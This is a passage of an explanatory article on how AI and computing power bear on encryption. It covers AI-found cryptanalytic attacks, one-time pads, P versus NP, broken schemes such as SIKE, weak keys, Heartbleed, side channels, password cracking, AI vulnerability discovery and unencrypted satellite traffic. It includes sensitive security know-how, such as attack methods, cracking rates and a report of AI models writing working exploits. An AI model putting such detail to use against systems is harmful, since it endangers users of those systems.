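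Running 150,000 projects would not necessarily produce 150,000 attacks, or even one on AES, because copies of a model tend to have similar ideas and no amount of searching will find a fast method that doesn't exist. *CryptanalysisBench* gives some idea, on a small scale, of how much extra time helps. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours for each task instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 designs with known attacks, up from 42, and at least one version of 75 of the 142 designs in the harder group, up from 61. In most of the new successes, the model had already spotted the weakness in the two-hour run and used the extra time to write the program or finish a calculation. Better ideas seldom came from more time but did come from better models, and training those also takes a great deal of processing power.

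Someone also has to check the results, which Green thinks is now the bottleneck because models are good at producing real results and even better at producing false ones that look real. An attack that recovers keys is easy to check by running it, but one that takes 2^89 operations is impractical to run. Checking 150,000 claims like the one about AES, with two researchers spending a month on each, would take about 25,000 years of skilled work. Computer-checked proofs help, but a person still has to make sure that the theorem expresses the intended claim.

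### Finding an attack once

Research has a big advantage over brute force because it doesn't have to be repeated for each key. Finding one AES key by trying them all reveals nothing about the next, but the $100,000 spent on the HAWK attack paid for a program that works on any HAWK-256 key in a few hours and can be copied for free. Fluri and colleagues point out that a single break affects every system that relies on the same cipher and may also expose past messages. Many of those systems are in hardware that takes years to replace.

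How easily an attack can be reused depends on what each run requires. The attack on SpoC takes two requests and hardly any calculation, so repeating it after the first success takes almost no effort. If the cube-root rumour about elliptic curves is right, breaking each key on a 256-bit curve would still cost millions of dollars, even for someone who knows the method. The attack on seven-round AES is impossible to carry out, even though anyone can copy the method.

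Keeping an attack secret delays its reuse, but perhaps not for long. Once people know that a weakness exists, they can use their own models to look for it with more confidence, and won't give up the way Claude did when it concluded that trying to break AES was hopeless.

### Failed searches and secret successes

Published results make AI cryptanalysis look more successful than it is, because researchers rarely announce that a model looked for an attack and found nothing. The AES researchers did disclose that their first runs found nothing, but if they had stopped there, probably nobody outside the company would have heard about those runs. The $100,000 figure also covers only a project that succeeded. Anthropic called the AES and HAWK attacks the strongest it had found up to July, but it didn't give the cost of all its searches, so the average cost per discovery is unknown.

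*CryptanalysisBench* and Tomokiyo's list are better evidence in this respect, because other people chose the targets before the models tried them. Their results differ. Most of the old ciphers on Tomokiyo's list were solved within weeks, but Mythos 5 failed at 386 of the benchmark's tasks under both time limits, and nearly all the full-strength designs without known attacks remained unbroken. Some of those designs may have no practical weakness.

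A second bias works in the opposite direction, because a developer that finds a dangerous attack has good reason not to publish it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about a problem with the scheme in June and released working code in July, when no one was using HAWK. But it has withheld the method behind its December disclosure.

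## Whether any encryption is proved to be unbreakable

No AI will ever find an attack on the one-time pad, because Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that none exists. RSA, AES and the other methods the internet relies on have no such proof.

### The one-time pad

A one-time pad is a list of random letters or digits, as long as the message, that only the sender and receiver have. They number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. To send YES (24, 4, 18) with the pad DTI (3, 19, 8), the sender adds the numbers in each position, subtracting 26 from any total above 25. The result is 1, 23, 0, or BXA. The receiver subtracts the pad to recover YES.

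There are 26³ = 17,576 possible pads, and a phone could try them all in an instant. The pad DTI turns BXA back into YES, but OXC turns it into NAY, and every other three-letter string is also produced by exactly one pad. The attacker is left with every possible message and no reason to prefer any of them.

Shannon proved that seeing the encrypted message should not change an attacker's estimate of what the original says. Only one pad turns a given three-letter message into BXA, and each pad has a probability of 1 in 17,576, so BXA is equally likely whatever the message was. An attacker who thought beforehand that YES had a 70% chance and NAY 30% should still think so after seeing BXA. The proof holds for messages of any length and computers of any speed, including quantum ones. Unlike the argument about the energy needed to count through AES keys, it doesn't depend on physics.

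The pad must be random, secret and at least as long as the message, and nobody may use it twice. Even then it only hides the message. An attacker who guesses that BXA means YES can replace it with QTG, which the receiver will decrypt as NAY. (Methods for detecting such changes with a similar proof exist, but they use up more secret random numbers.)

Shannon also proved that no cipher can be this secure if it has fewer possible keys than possible messages. An attacker who tried every key could then rule out some messages, because no key would produce them. With AES-128, about 20 characters of English are normally enough to leave only one key that gives sensible text. An eavesdropper therefore has all the information needed to find the key, and lacks only the computing power.

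Before using a one-time pad, two parties have to secretly share as much random data as they will ever want to send. Washington and Moscow did this for their hotline, but a browser can't do it with a website it has never visited.

### Venona

Suppose the sender reuses the pad DTI to encrypt WAR as ZTZ. Subtracting ZTZ from BXA gives 2, 4, 1, and so does subtracting WAR from YES, because the pad cancels out. An attacker who guesses that the second message is WAR can add these numbers to it and get YES, the first message. A wrong guess such as HIM gives JMN. With longer messages, a wrong guess almost never produces sensible text.

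The Soviet Union made this mistake in early 1942, when its printers, under wartime pressure, duplicated about 35,000 pages of pads. US Army codebreakers began studying Soviet messages in 1943 and used punched-card machines to find pairs encrypted with the same page. They also had to reconstruct the codebooks that Soviet clerks used to turn words into numbers before applying the pad. When the project, known as Venona, ended in 1980, they had read at least parts of about 3,000 messages. These helped identify Klaus Fuchs, who had passed on secrets of the atomic bomb. Messages encrypted with unduplicated pages are still unreadable and will remain so if the pads were random.

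### One-way functions

Practical encryption depends on one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but almost impossible to reverse. Multiplying two primes appears to be one, but nobody has proved that any one-way functions exist. Rafael Pass, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, told Ornes (2023, *Inside the quest for unbreakable encryption*) that whether they do "is really the most important problem".

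Every secure public-key method contains such a function. To make a key, the owner picks random numbers and runs a program that turns them into a public key. An attacker who could run that program backwards would get random numbers that lead to the same public key, and could use them to make a working secret key.

AES needs a one-way function too, because anyone who could reverse the calculation that turns a key into an encrypted block of known text would have the key. A proof that one-way functions exist would show that secure symmetric ciphers are possible, since researchers have shown how to build one from any one-way function. It wouldn't prove that AES itself is secure. It also wouldn't show that secure public-key encryption is possible, because nobody knows how to build that from an arbitrary one-way function.

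### What P = NP would imply

Complexity theorists call a problem easy if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of easy problems, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Factoring belongs to NP because the factors are easy to check by multiplying them. Most experts think that some problems in NP are not in P, but no one has proved it.

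If P equalled NP, there would be no one-way functions. An attacker with a block of known text and its AES encryption could ask whether any key starting with 0 encrypts the text to that result. This is an NP problem because a key that works is easy to check, so a fast program could answer it. The attacker could then work out the remaining bits the same way, and would have a 128-bit key after 128 questions.

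A "fast" method might still be too slow to use. If the number of steps grew as the hundredth power of the key length, each answer for a 128-bit key would take about 2^700 steps.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that he had been 97% sure that P and NP differ. He lowered this to 95% in October, after AI models disproved a related conjecture, and raised it to 96% in November because Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a version of the problem about formulas built from addition and multiplication. AI can therefore prove that problems are hard as well as find ways to solve them. P versus NP itself was still open.

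### Why P ≠ NP would not secure a cipher

A proof that P and NP differ would show that, for some problem in NP, every fast program fails on some inputs. Those inputs could be extremely rare, so the proof would not establish that any cipher is secure, which requires almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a public-key method in 1978 that shows the difference. It is based on the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. This is one of the hardest problems in NP, meaning that a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every other problem in NP.

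The key's owner starts with an easy list, such as 2, 3, 7, 14 and 30, in which each number is greater than the sum of those before it. Multiplying each by 17 and keeping the remainder after division by 61 gives 34, 51, 58, 55 and 22, which is the public key. To send the bits 10110, the sender adds the public key's first, third and fourth numbers and gets 147. The owner multiplies 147 by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and gets a remainder of 23 after division by 61. The only numbers in the easy list that add up to 23 are the first, third and fourth (2, 7 and 14), so the bits are 10110.

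In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to break the method. The general problem is as hard as ever, but the method made each key by disguising an easy list of numbers, and Shamir's attack could recover an easy list from the key.

Factoring probably isn't one of the hardest problems in NP, so someone could find a fast way to factor every RSA key without settling whether P equals NP.

Lattice cryptography has the best answer to the problem of rare hard cases. Regev proved that anyone who can solve random examples of learning with errors could use a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems in their hardest cases. This rules out the kind of failure that broke Merkle and Hellman's system. But security still depends on the assumption that the hardest cases are hard, and the proof guarantees little about the specific parameter sizes that ML-KEM uses.

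A proof of hardness would also need to guarantee a usefully large number of steps. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that the number of steps for a certain calculation on an n × n table grows faster than any fixed power of n. If we ignore the unknown constants in the formula and use base 2, the proof guarantees only about 65,000 steps when n is 256.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on the answers to these questions. He imagined a teacher trying to embarrass the young mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss with problems whose solutions are easy to check.

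| World | What the teacher can do | Ciphers with short keys | Public-key encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | nothing, since Gauss solves every such problem quickly | no | no |
| Heuristica | find a problem that defeats Gauss, but only after about as much work as solving it takes | no | no |
| Pessiland | easily set problems that defeat Gauss, but not solve them either | no | no |
| Minicrypt | set problems that defeat Gauss and know the answers | yes | no |
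| Cryptomania | agree on a problem and its answer with another pupil while Gauss listens | yes | yes |

A proof that P and NP differ would rule out only Algorithmica. Pessiland has plenty of hard problems, but they are useless for encryption because whoever encrypts a message must be able to create a problem together with its solution. The one-time pad works in all five worlds.

We appear to live in Cryptomania. AI Frontiers reports a broad consensus that the first three worlds are unlikely, but raises the concern that we may be in Minicrypt instead. In Minicrypt, digital signatures would still work because they can be built from hash functions, but strangers could no longer safely agree on a secret.

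In Minicrypt, two people agreeing on a key would still have a small advantage over an eavesdropper. In the 1970s Merkle found a way for two people to agree on a key by doing n steps of work each, while an eavesdropper would need about n² steps to find the key. If each did 2^40 steps, which takes a laptop several minutes, the eavesdropper would need about 2^80. A machine doing 10^21 steps a second would finish in about 20 minutes, so processing power alone could defeat key exchange in Minicrypt.

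### How SIKE fell

SIKE, the key-exchange method that researchers broke in 2022, shows how suddenly a trusted assumption can fail. It used isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another. Each party followed a secret route of these maps through a huge network of curves and published the last curve. Finding the route from only the first and last curves seems very hard. But for both parties to compute the same secret, each also had to publish where their maps sent certain points.

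A few weeks after NIST kept SIKE in its competition as an alternate, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven used those extra points to work out the route. Their program broke the smallest version, which was supposed to be as hard to break as AES-128, in 62 minutes on one core of a 2013 server processor. Ornes reports that the most difficult version took a few hours on an ordinary desktop computer.

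The shorter attack used about 10^13 processor cycles, or 2^43, which is 85 bits below a security level of 128 bits. The world's stock of AI chips, growing 3.3-fold a year, would take about 50 years to grow by the equivalent factor of 2^85. Castryck and Decru weren't looking for an attack. "We just tried to generalize it," Decru told Ornes. Finding isogenies in general may still be hard, since the attack relied on extra information that SIKE published.

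Earlier the same year, cryptographers had broken Rainbow, a signature scheme that had survived three rounds of NIST's analysis. McEliece, a public-key method based on error-correcting codes, had resisted attack for nearly 50 years. According to AI Frontiers, an attack published in August 2026 with some help from AI brought McEliece's estimated strength below NIST's thresholds.

### The argument that AI could end public-key encryption

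Public-key encryption depends on a few unproved assumptions, some of which have already failed. AI Frontiers argues that AI should be unusually good at finding the next failure, because an attack either recovers the key or doesn't, which gives a clear signal for training a model by trial and error. Developers can also produce a series of weakened ciphers that are increasingly hard to break. The argument is plausible, but it applies best to attacks that a computer can run in full.

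The essay also notes that few people do this work. The main archive for cryptography research received about 2,300 papers in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers, and perhaps only a few hundred in any one area of post-quantum cryptography. AI models could supply far more hours of work, and they follow up tedious leads. The results of 2026 support this.

The evidence is much weaker for the essay's boldest suggestion, that any structure that lets strangers agree on a secret may also let an eavesdropper find it. Breaking several schemes doesn't show that every possible scheme has a weakness, and cryptographers propose many risky schemes so that others will test them.

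But public-key encryption could become unusable even without such a law. NIST says that new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use, so attackers might break algorithms faster than people could replace them. Browsers have moved to ML-KEM much faster, but satellites and industrial equipment are more likely to take that long.

If public-key encryption failed, AI Frontiers expects that people would share keys in person or rely on an intermediary that already has a secret key for each user, as a mobile network does through its SIM cards. Because the intermediary could read everything, the essay suggests dividing its job among, say, five providers in different countries, so that at least three would have to cooperate to reconstruct a key.

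### The argument that mathematics forbids it

*Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* argues the opposite, that no AI can break encryption based on factoring, discrete logarithms or lattice problems, however intelligent it is. According to the paper, these problems have no fast solution, and an AI is a program on an ordinary computer, so it cannot solve them quickly.

The conclusion follows if those problems have no fast solution, but nobody has proved that they don't. The article calls the strength of these schemes "a conjecture" that a breakthrough could overturn, but its title omits this caveat. The article also equates cracking RSA or AES with proving P = NP, which is wrong for RSA because factoring could be easy even if P and NP differ.

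One part of the article's argument rests on a theorem. An attack on elliptic curves that only adds and compares points needs about √n steps, so Pollard's rho is about as good as such an attack can be. The article's further claim that well-chosen curves have no other structure to exploit is an assumption. The same theorem applies to ordinary Diffie-Hellman, but the number field sieve needs far fewer steps there. If the December 2026 reports about elliptic curves are right, AI models have found a way around the limit for those curves too.

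The article also relies on AI's track record, stating that AI "has produced no new algorithms here". That was no longer true after Claude's attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES in July 2026. The article correctly explains why a neural network can't learn to decrypt AES by looking at encrypted data, but that explanation doesn't apply to a model that reads the cipher's design and reasons about it, as Claude did.

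Constantin quotes Anthropic and OpenAI as saying that the weaknesses they found in December "have always existed". If so, the affected methods were already weak while people were citing their mathematics as a reason to trust them. An AI could no more break a mathematical law than a person could, but it might break encryption that people only believe is protected by one.

In October, AI models had disproved another such belief, the exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns puzzles with n true-or-false unknowns. Each clue assigns true or false to three unknowns and is satisfied if at least one of them has the assigned value. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's model found a method whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than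 n. Researchers had relied on the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard to solve.

This broke nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the method tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 unknowns and clues, while the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the method gives nothing new for many other NP problems, including choosing numbers that add up to a given total. Disproving an assumption can therefore leave encryption intact, as it did here, or break it, as happened with SIKE, and we can't tell which until we see the attack.

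Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* on 27 November that it would be "astonishing" luck if every current method survived the new AI mathematicians "without a scratch". He stressed that he had no specific information about a dangerous attack. Eight days later, the two companies confirmed that their models had found weaknesses in encryption in use at the time.

### Fortnow's puzzle

Before these discoveries, Fortnow asked in Computational Complexity's *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?* (2025) why encryption was holding up so well. He noted that computers had become good at translation, Go, protein folding and planning routes, all of which had once seemed too hard, yet attackers who got into secure systems never did so by breaking the encryption. He called this world "Optiland", where "only the problems we want to be hard are hard".

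Fortnow's tentative explanation is that machine learning works by compression. A network finds the structure in its data and discards the randomness. Encrypted data looks completely random, so nothing is left to learn. He said he had no formal version of this idea and that the question was still a big mystery to him.

Three differences may partly explain why encryption has held up better than other hard computing problems. A delivery route that is 2% too long is still useful, but an AES key with one wrong bit produces nonsense, with no sign that the guess was close. Cryptographers can also make their problems harder at will, while a biologist can't choose an easier protein. And cryptographers stop using schemes that fail, so the ones we rely on are those that have survived attack.

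Fortnow's idea fits AES better than public-key encryption. An RSA key is the product of two primes, which gives an attacker a lot of structure to work with, even though the key may look random. The discoveries of 2026 fit this pattern. Claude broke HAWK by finding a symmetry in its lattice, and Anthropic's quantum attack exploits the repeating blocks in structured lattices. The full AES has lost almost none of its strength.

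## Reaching the data without breaking the cipher

Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, said in his 2003 Turing Award lecture that "cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated". *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography* (Kabay, 2004) reports that Shamir knew of no major security failure in which the attackers had used heavy cryptanalysis, because they usually had much easier methods.

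Shamir also cited official figures for American wiretaps in 2002. Federal investigators encountered no encryption. State and local investigators found it in 16 of about 1,300 cases, and it never kept them from getting the evidence they needed. These figures mainly reflect how few suspects used encryption at the time. In later years, investigators reported hundreds of wiretaps they couldn't decrypt.

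Schneier explains why attackers prefer routes other than breaking the cipher. Longer keys strongly favour the defender, but software has no equivalent. Someone who discovers a new flaw can gain an advantage overnight and lose it the next night when a fix comes out.

### Predictable keys

An AES-128 key has 2^128 possible values only if the software that generates it can produce all of them. In 2006 a developer of Debian, a popular version of the Linux operating system, removed code from its copy of OpenSSL, the most widely used encryption library, because the code kept triggering warnings in a debugging tool. That code fed random data into the key generator. Almost the only input left was the number that Linux assigns to each running program, which had at most 32,768 values.

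For nearly two years, Debian and related systems such as Ubuntu therefore chose each key from about 2^15 possibilities. After Debian disclosed the mistake in May 2008, the security researcher H. D. Moore generated all the keys of the most common types in a few hours on 31 processor cores. A survey begun that month found weak keys on about 1.5% of 50,000 secure web servers.

Other keys are weak only because they share a prime factor with another key. Suppose one device has the RSA key 1,411 (17 × 83) and another has 1,513 (17 × 89). Euclid's method finds the common factor, 17, in four divisions, which breaks both keys. In 2012 Nadia Heninger, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned nearly every address on the internet and collected more than 11 million different RSA keys. Comparing them pair by pair would have taken about 30 years on one processor core. A faster method, which multiplies the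 keys together and looks for common factors in batches, took 1.3 hours on a rented machine and cost about $5.

"Mining Your Ps and Qs", a 2012 paper, describes how researchers recovered the secret keys of about 64,000 secure servers, or 0.5% of those they had found, by looking for public keys that shared a prime factor. Most were routers, firewalls and similar devices that make their keys when first switched on, before they have collected much random data. Two devices of the same model could therefore pick the same first prime but different second ones, and anyone with both public keys could quickly compute the shared prime and then both secret keys. Factoring a single 1,024-bit key without this flaw, using the number field sieve, would cost about $28 million.

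In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and elsewhere described ROCA, a flaw in Infineon chips. To save time, the chips generated the primes for their keys with a formula that could produce only a tiny fraction of the primes of the required length. An attacker who guessed part of the formula's input could work out the rest using Don Coppersmith's 1996 method. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 140 years on one processor core and cost $20,000 to $40,000, whereas a properly made key would take about a trillion GPU-years. The work is easy to split among processors, so 50,000 cores could finish it in about a day. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly 760,000 identity cards with the chips.

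An even simpler failure came to light in October 2026. The Indian certificate authority eMudhra had eight signing keys on the elliptic curve P-384, where Pollard's rho needs about 2^192 steps to find a randomly chosen key. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) describes recovering all eight almost instantly, because one of the secret keys was the number 4 and the others were also small. *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?* (shenetworks, 2026) gives the largest as 237. An attacker only has to compute G, 2G, 3G and so on, where G is the curve's public base point, until the result matches the public key.

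Anyone who did this could have impersonated any website, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). The attacker would also have had to intercept the victim's traffic. Cloudflare pointed out this condition in 2025, after another authority issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's addresses without permission. eMudhra blamed a script error and said it had found no evidence of misuse, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities, Exits Global SSL/TLS* (2026).

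The keys had gone unnoticed for about 18 months. In *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*, Hanno (2026) recounts nearly finding one. He maintains a tool that detects weak keys and had already generated the keys for secret numbers up to 16, but hadn't yet added them to his regular scans.

### Heartbleed

Even a random key doesn't protect data if the software leaks it. A browser and a server can check that a connection is still open by sending a short "heartbeat" message, which the other side sends back. The message states its own length. From 2012 to 2014, OpenSSL didn't check that length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory. That memory could include passwords, other people's messages and the server's secret key.

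The flaw, known as Heartbleed, affected about half a million secure websites, or roughly 17% of them. Cloudflare doubted that attackers could get secret keys this way, so it set up a vulnerable server and challenged people to steal its key. Within hours, one person had obtained the key after sending about 2.5 million requests, and another needed only about 100,000. Recognising the key takes very little computation. A program divides the server's public RSA number by each piece of leaked memory, and a piece that divides it exactly is one of the secret primes.

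Replacing the software stopped the leak, but any key already stolen was still unsafe. Websites also had to get new keys and certificates, and many were slow to do so.

### Timing, power and sound

Other attacks measure a device while it uses a key. The small RSA example earlier had the secret exponent 875, which is 1101101011 in binary. A simple program raises a number to this power by going through the bits. It squares its running result at each bit, and also multiplies by the original number if the bit is 1. The multiplication takes extra time and electricity, so someone with a sensitive enough power meter could read the secret exponent from the pattern.

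Paul Kocher described timing attacks in 1996, and a few years later he and his colleagues extracted keys from smart cards by measuring their power use. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh showed that an attacker didn't need to touch the device. They recovered a 1,024-bit RSA key from a server on their local network in about two hours by timing its answers to 1.4 million requests. Ten years later, Adi Shamir and two colleagues recovered a 4,096-bit key by recording the faint sounds a laptop made while it spent about an hour decrypting messages they had chosen.

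AES can leak in the same way. Its lookup tables are stored in the computer's memory, and the key affects which entries the processor fetches. In 2006 Dag Arne Osvik, Shamir and Eran Tromer used this to recover the key to an encrypted disk, after 65 milliseconds of measurement and three seconds of calculation. Brute force would take billions of years even at 10^21 keys a second. But their program had to run on the same computer as the encryption, and an attacker who can run a program there can often get the data in other ways.

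Programmers can defend against many of these attacks by writing code that performs the same steps whatever the key is, and modern processors have built-in AES instructions that avoid the lookup tables. New algorithms still bring new leaks. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that some software for Kyber (now ML-KEM) used a division whose duration depended on secret data. They recovered keys from small devices in minutes to hours, without solving the lattice problem that Kyber's security depends on.

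### Stolen keys and tokens

Someone with a stolen key needs no more computing power to use it than its owner does. In 2023 hackers working for China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign the tokens that keep users logged in. They used it to forge tokens and read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US Commerce Secretary. A government review in 2024 found that Microsoft still didn't know how they got the key.

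An attacker can also steal the token itself. Later in 2023, someone broke into the customer support system of Okta, a company that manages logins for other companies, and copied files belonging to 134 customers. Some files contained tokens that were still valid, which the attacker used to take over the sessions of five customers. Until a token expires or the service cancels it, a thief can use it without the password or the code sent to the owner's phone.

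People also publish keys by accident, for example in code they post online. Ferry and Valadon (2026), in *private key leaks insights from certificate transparency*, matched leaked keys with website certificates and checked which certificates were still valid, since anyone with the key to a valid certificate could impersonate the site.

### Guessing passwords

Processing power matters far more when a person has chosen the secret. Websites normally store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A thief who copies the file of hashes can hash one guess after another and look for a match. The thief needs that file, an encrypted disk or something similar, because a login page allows only a few wrong guesses.

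An American keyboard has 95 printable characters, so there are 95^8, or about 6.6 × 10^15, possible eight-character passwords. Trying them all at 10^11 guesses a second takes about 18 hours. This no longer requires a large machine. In benchmarks of the password-guessing program Hashcat, one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card released in 2025, tests about 220 billion guesses a second against MD5, an old and very fast hash. At that rate, it would finish in a little over eight hours.

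A website can slow the search by using a hash designed to be slow. One such hash, bcrypt, repeats its main calculation as many times as the website chooses. At a typical setting of 4,096 repetitions, the same card can make only about 2,300 guesses a second, while a user who logs in waits a fraction of a second longer. The times below are for trying every random password of a given length.

| Length | Fast hash, 10^11 guesses a second | bcrypt, one card | bcrypt, a million cards |
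|---|---|---|---|
| 8 characters | 18 hours | 90,000 years | 33 days |
| 10 characters | 19 years | 810 million years | 810 years |
| 12 characters | 170,000 years | 7 trillion years | 7 million years |

A very large computer could therefore find an eight-character password even with slow hashing, but not a 12-character one. With a fast hash, a machine testing 10^21 guesses a second would test every 12-character password in nine minutes and every 16-character one in 1,400 years. Newer slow hashes, such as Argon2, also fill a large block of memory for each guess, which limits how many guesses a graphics card can test at once.

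These times assume random passwords, which people rarely choose. Attackers start with passwords from earlier thefts and variations on them, such as a name with a year at the end. In 2012 thieves took the hashes of about 117 million LinkedIn passwords. LinkedIn had used a fast hash and hadn't added random data to each password, so a thief could check each guess against every account at once. A website that later obtained the file said it had recovered about 90% of the passwords in three days.

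AI can improve an attacker's password guesses. In 2017 researchers trained a neural network called PassGAN on leaked passwords. Combining its guesses with those of Hashcat, a password-cracking tool, matched 51% to 73% more passwords than Hashcat alone. This approach doesn't help with passwords that a computer picked at random, because they have no patterns to learn.

### Flaws AI models found in cryptographic software

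By 2026, AI models had become very good at finding programming errors like the one that caused Heartbleed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model found weaknesses in the most popular cryptography libraries' code for TLS, the remote-login system SSH, and a common way of using AES. Some would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages. All were mistakes in the software, unlike the mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December.

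The researchers gave the model a program's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability, and assigned each copy of the model a different file. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, one of them 27 years old. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Extra processing power helps here because it allows more runs, each with a reasonable chance of finding a flaw.

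wolfSSL, the company behind an encryption library of the same name, confirms that the model was better than its other tools. It was already spending thousands of dollars a month on tests with earlier AI models, besides its human reviews and conventional testing. Mythos Preview found eight flaws that all of these had missed. The most serious, by the public list that Anthropic (2026) maintains, allowed anyone to forge a certificate for any website. In another, the library accepted a signature made of zeros, which takes no computation to produce.

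OpenSSL has had far more scrutiny, especially since Heartbleed. Even so, the security company AISLE says its AI system found all twelve flaws that OpenSSL announced in January 2026 (quoted in Schneier (2026), *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*). Some dated back to 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. AISLE sells the system, but OpenSSL's own records also credit AISLE's researchers.

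The number of flaws can make the danger look greater than it is. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* describes one from April that made the AES code read up to 15 bytes past the end of its input, and rates it as low severity. Heartbleed, by contrast, let an attacker read up to 64 kilobytes of memory at a time.

Less-used code has had worse problems. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 1*, confirmed seven bugs in Cloudflare's experimental library CIRCL. One completely defeated a type of encryption that is supposed to restrict a file to certain users. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, reports that another search, of 25 projects, found protections that had silently stopped working. It led to fixes in OpenSSH, the most common SSH software.

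### Whether defenders can repair the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models. Carlini and colleagues compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, but developers now routinely use them to find bugs. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can fix bugs before releasing new code, but warn that the transition may be "tumultuous".

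Some repairs have been fast. wolfSSL says it takes 36 hours on average to fix a reported flaw, and Cloudflare has fixed all seven bugs in CIRCL. Fort says in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that OpenSSL accepted AISLE's own fixes for half of the flaws AISLE had found. Outside cryptography, OpenAI says its model found and patched nearly 1,000 security problems in the Linux kernel (reported in Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*).

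Across open-source software, finding flaws is much faster than fixing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew that 629 of those flaws, about 12%, had been fixed. An earlier count by The Next Web put the number of fixes at 97. Anthropic's models had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and found that 94% were real. Anthropic says that human review limits how many it can report.

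The maintainers who receive these reports are often volunteers. The Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants from AI and technology companies to help them cope. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic promises $35 million in credits for using AI on open-source security.

AI-written fixes would clear the backlog faster if they were reliable. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models from earlier in 2026 to repair six serious and complex flaws. Few of the patches blocked every way to trigger the flaw without changing how the program behaved. Many passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, so a maintainer who trusted them would stop looking for a flaw that was still there. Six hard cases can't establish a success rate for ordinary bugs,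 and newer models may do better.

A clean result from one model doesn't show that a program is safe either. In August 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data-transfer program curl, wrote that tools from Anthropic and OpenAI could find nothing more in it. AISLE's system then sent him 29 reports, six of which turned out to be security flaws, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). An attacker with a different or better model might find what the defenders' model missed.

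Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can exploit it against anyone who hasn't installed the update. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, most of them already fixed, and it picked 40 that looked usable in an attack. It wrote working attacks for more than half of those without further help. AI therefore gives people less time to install updates, and many routers, cars and industrial machines rarely receive any.

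## Decrypting radio links

Anyone in range with the right antenna can record a radio signal without leaving a trace, whereas an eavesdropper has to reach a cable to tap it. Radio traffic is therefore especially easy to collect now for decryption later.

Radio equipment tends to be small, cheap and long-lived. Many of its ciphers date from the 1980s and 1990s, when chips were slow and export rules limited the strength of encryption companies could sell abroad. Standards bodies kept some of these ciphers secret, so outsiders couldn't check them. The protection on radio links therefore ranges from none to the same level as a secure web page.

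### Satellite links without encryption

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator. Most are simple repeaters, which pick up a signal from the ground and send it back down over an area that can be 10,000 kilometres across. *Don't Look Up* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this traffic a person with little money could read.

Researchers from the University of California San Diego and the University of Maryland put a television dish on a roof in La Jolla, California. The dish, a motor to turn it, a receiver and a tuner card cost about $650, or $800 according to UC San Diego's *The Sky Is Full of Secrets*. In one week in August 2024, without transmitting anything, they found 39 satellites with 411 active transponders, the relays that each carry a separate signal, and recorded each transponder for three to ten minutes.

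Half of the links carried unencrypted internet traffic. Organisations can protect such traffic with IPsec, a standard way to encrypt everything sent between two networks, but only 6% of the transponders that yielded internet packets used it consistently.

Some of the exposed traffic had been encrypted earlier in its journey. A mobile phone encrypts its calls to the nearest tower, but towers in remote places often pass them on by satellite. In nine hours the team saw the phone numbers of 2,711 T-Mobile users and the contents of calls and texts. T-Mobile used IPsec for this traffic, but with a setting that encrypts nothing. AT&T's Mexican network was sending secret keys for phones' 4G connections without encryption. Other links carried passwords for Walmart's inventory system in Mexico, repair orders from the national electricity company and the live positions of Mexican military equipment.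 Most ordinary web browsing stayed private, because websites and apps encrypt it themselves.

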